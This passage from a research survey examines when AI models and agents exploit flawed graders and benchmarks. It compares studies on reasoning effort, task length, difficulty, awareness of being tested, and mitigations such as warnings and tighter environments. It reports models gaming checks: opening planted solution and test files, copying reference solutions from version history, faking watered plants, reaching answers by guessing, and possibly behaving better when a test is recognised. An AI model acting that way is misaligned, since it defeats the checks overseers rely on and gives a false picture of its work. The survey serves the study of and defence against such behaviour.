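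However, the Instruct model's low score in Boat Race looks more like incompetence than exploitation, because its visible reward was also low, at −19.9. In Tomato Watering, where the agent can make dry plants appear watered, the thinking model did worse, with a visible reward of 7.8 but a hidden score of 3.8, while the Instruct model got 5.0 on both. Reasoning can help a model both understand the task and find the loophole, and which effect is stronger depends on the game.

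### Longer tasks

Thaman also links task steps into chains, so that each step uses the results of earlier ones. "Chain length" in that paper means the number of linked steps, not the length of a chain of thought. The exploit rate is low for chains of one or two steps, rises moderately up to four, jumps at five and then levels off.

Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step, which in all four kinds of task is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see. Until then, a model can verify its own work. Five-step chains therefore differ from four-step ones in the kind of work they require, as well as in length. Models can exploit earlier steps, as o3 did when it cut short the log search in the second step, but they have a stronger incentive to do so at the fifth.

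The jump is also based on few cases. Thaman ran five chains of each length per model, or 65 of each length across all 13 models. The average exploit rate of 8.1% at five steps would correspond to about five of those 65 chains.

Longer tasks also give a model more opportunities to exploit flaws. A model with a constant 1.7% chance of exploiting each step would exploit at least one step in 8.2% of five-step chains. The rate per task can therefore rise with task length even if the model is no more inclined to exploit a flaw late in a task than at the start.

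Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, studied when exploits happen during a run. They put a folder with the solution and tests in the environment for each of 89 command-line tasks and logged every time a model opened those files. In half of the runs with an exploit, the first one happened in the first quarter of the run. This is evidence against the idea that models mostly resort to shortcuts after a long struggle.

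Length alone does not determine the exploitation rate either. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave models very long software tasks and found an attempted exploit in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. GPT-5.5 submitted work containing a clear attempt to bypass the checks in 26.0% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5%. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 such submissions across the models tested, so none earned a reward.

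The effects of reasoning effort and task length can also be hard to separate. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), higher effort made agents take more turns on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. On τ²-bench, another test of agents, they wrote more in about the same number of turns. A higher exploit rate at high effort could therefore come from deeper thought in each turn or from more turns.

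### Right answers by unintended methods

Models can take shortcuts even without tools or a planted loophole. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined models' solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, looking for those that used guessing, searching or recall instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. One problem was to find six consecutive primes with a given product. A model estimated that the primes were near 200,162, tried numbers in that range until a sequence matched, and got full marks.

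Such shortcuts appeared in 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Among answers marked correct in the two harder groups, the share that used shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Some answers were also easier to guess than others, and the rate was 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics test, compared with 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

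A panel of language models made these judgements. On 300 expert-labelled solutions, it caught 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would undercount only if more than about 30% of solutions really contained a shortcut. The false-alarm rate is probably lower in the full set, because the expert sample deliberately included many solutions that an earlier judge had flagged. The lower rates reported for individual models may still be too high.

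Ren and colleagues conjecture that reinforcement learning encourages these shortcuts. A reward for the final answer is as large for a lucky guess as for a derivation, and a guess is more likely to be rewarded than giving up. They did not run a training experiment to test this, and their results fit it only partly. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, took shortcuts in 60.4% of its solutions, the highest rate of any model they tested. Later versions in three model families mostly took fewer shortcuts. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but rose again to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

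It is also debatable whether this behaviour is reward hacking. The standard prompt included instructions to reason step by step and give a final answer, but no rule against trial and error. The shortcuts defeat the purpose of the test, but a user who only wanted the six primes might be satisfied.

### Difficulty, capability and awareness of tests

Task difficulty is one of the more consistent predictors of exploitation. In Thaman's benchmark, all eight models in the table exploited the hard variants more than the standard tasks. Roth and colleagues also found more exploitation on harder tasks, although they measured difficulty by how long models took, which confounds difficulty with length. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), the harder the programming task, the more of the eight models tended to attempt exploits.

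Models usually think longer about hard questions, so a study that simply compared long and short responses would find more exploitation in the long ones even if thinking had no effect.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) suggests that hard tasks lead to more cheating partly because the model is failing at them. The researchers identified a direction in a model's activations associated with a task going badly. Suppressing it cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. Suppressing a direction for tasks that were hard but progressing cut the rate only to 77%, close to the 83% from suppressing an unrelated direction for nostalgia. A model that is failing might both think longer and cheat more, without the extra thinking causing the cheating.

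Greater capability can raise or lower the exploit rate. A weak model may be unable to carry out an exploit, as in the task with the missing article, or may resort to one because it can't solve the problem. Comparisons between models of different ability can therefore give opposite results on different tests.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely mentioned that they might be in a test, but the researchers could read only part of most models' reasoning, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. More reasoning could give a model more time to recognise the test, which would lower its exploit rate there but not in ordinary use.

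### Warnings, ways out and tighter environments

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One offered the model an alternative to completing an impossible task, such as skipping it. This greatly reduced exploitation by the OpenAI models and Grok 4, but exploitation by the other models stayed the same or rose slightly. The change worked best on the missing-article task, where the exploit rate fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model.

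The other change was an instruction not to use the specific exploit. It lowered the overall exploitation rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated exploitation in the sales task but had less effect in the programming settings. Developers can give such an instruction only if they already know about the exploit.

Roth and colleagues tested vaguer warnings. GPT-5.6-Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks with no warning and 15.9% with a general instruction to avoid unintended solutions. It never opened them when the prompt ruled out solution and test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general instruction (59.8%) than with no warning (47.7%), and still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when the prompt explicitly forbade reading that folder. The rates without a warning are harder to interpret because the notice in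 the folder describes the files but includes no instruction to leave them alone.

A strict prompt can also discourage honest attempts. Ren and colleagues' strictest prompt required the model to commit to a method in advance and to abstain if a key step was a guess. Shortcuts fell from 22.3% of solutions to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Most of the lost accuracy came from shortcuts, but the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

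In Thaman's tests, changing the environment reduced exploitation more than most of these prompts did. Putting the grader's files out of the model's reach, checking intermediate steps and making the final checks stricter cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed almost as many tasks as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%).

### Newer models

Newer models have replaced those in the effort experiment and in Thaman's benchmark. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined more recent models' successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, for clear evidence of deliberate exploitation. The table shows the share of tasks with at least one successful run containing such evidence.

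| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Most of the exploits involved finding the reference solution in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to that history or to the internet, so the sharp falls may partly reflect different test conditions. The figures compare only releases, so they don't show whether reasoning effort still affects exploitation in these models.

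A model's exploit rate depends on the benchmark. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on two other benchmarks. The models exploited 78% to 100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions, and at most 2% in EvilGenie, another set of programming tasks. The ranking of models also changes between benchmarks. Recent Claude models had rates of zero on Thaman's standard tasks, but in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the two Claude models had the highest rates, 69% and 76%. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) flagged most runs on one benchmark and none on AIME 2025.

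### What this means for a model that varies its depth

Neither shallow nor deep reasoning is reliably safer for a system that chooses how much to think. Limiting a model to low effort would have reduced average exploitation in all six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested, but turning reasoning off would have increased it in both Claude models compared with low effort. The best setting also varied between tasks, so a developer would need to test a model at every depth it can choose, on tasks like those it will be used for.

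Those tests should use the same tasks at each reasoning depth. Suppose a model exploits 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, whether or not it thinks. It receives equal numbers of both and thinks on 10% of the easy tasks and 90% of the hard ones. In its logs, 18.2% of thinking responses and 3.8% of non-thinking ones would contain exploits, even though thinking made no difference. Running every task in both modes would give an exploit rate of 11% in each.
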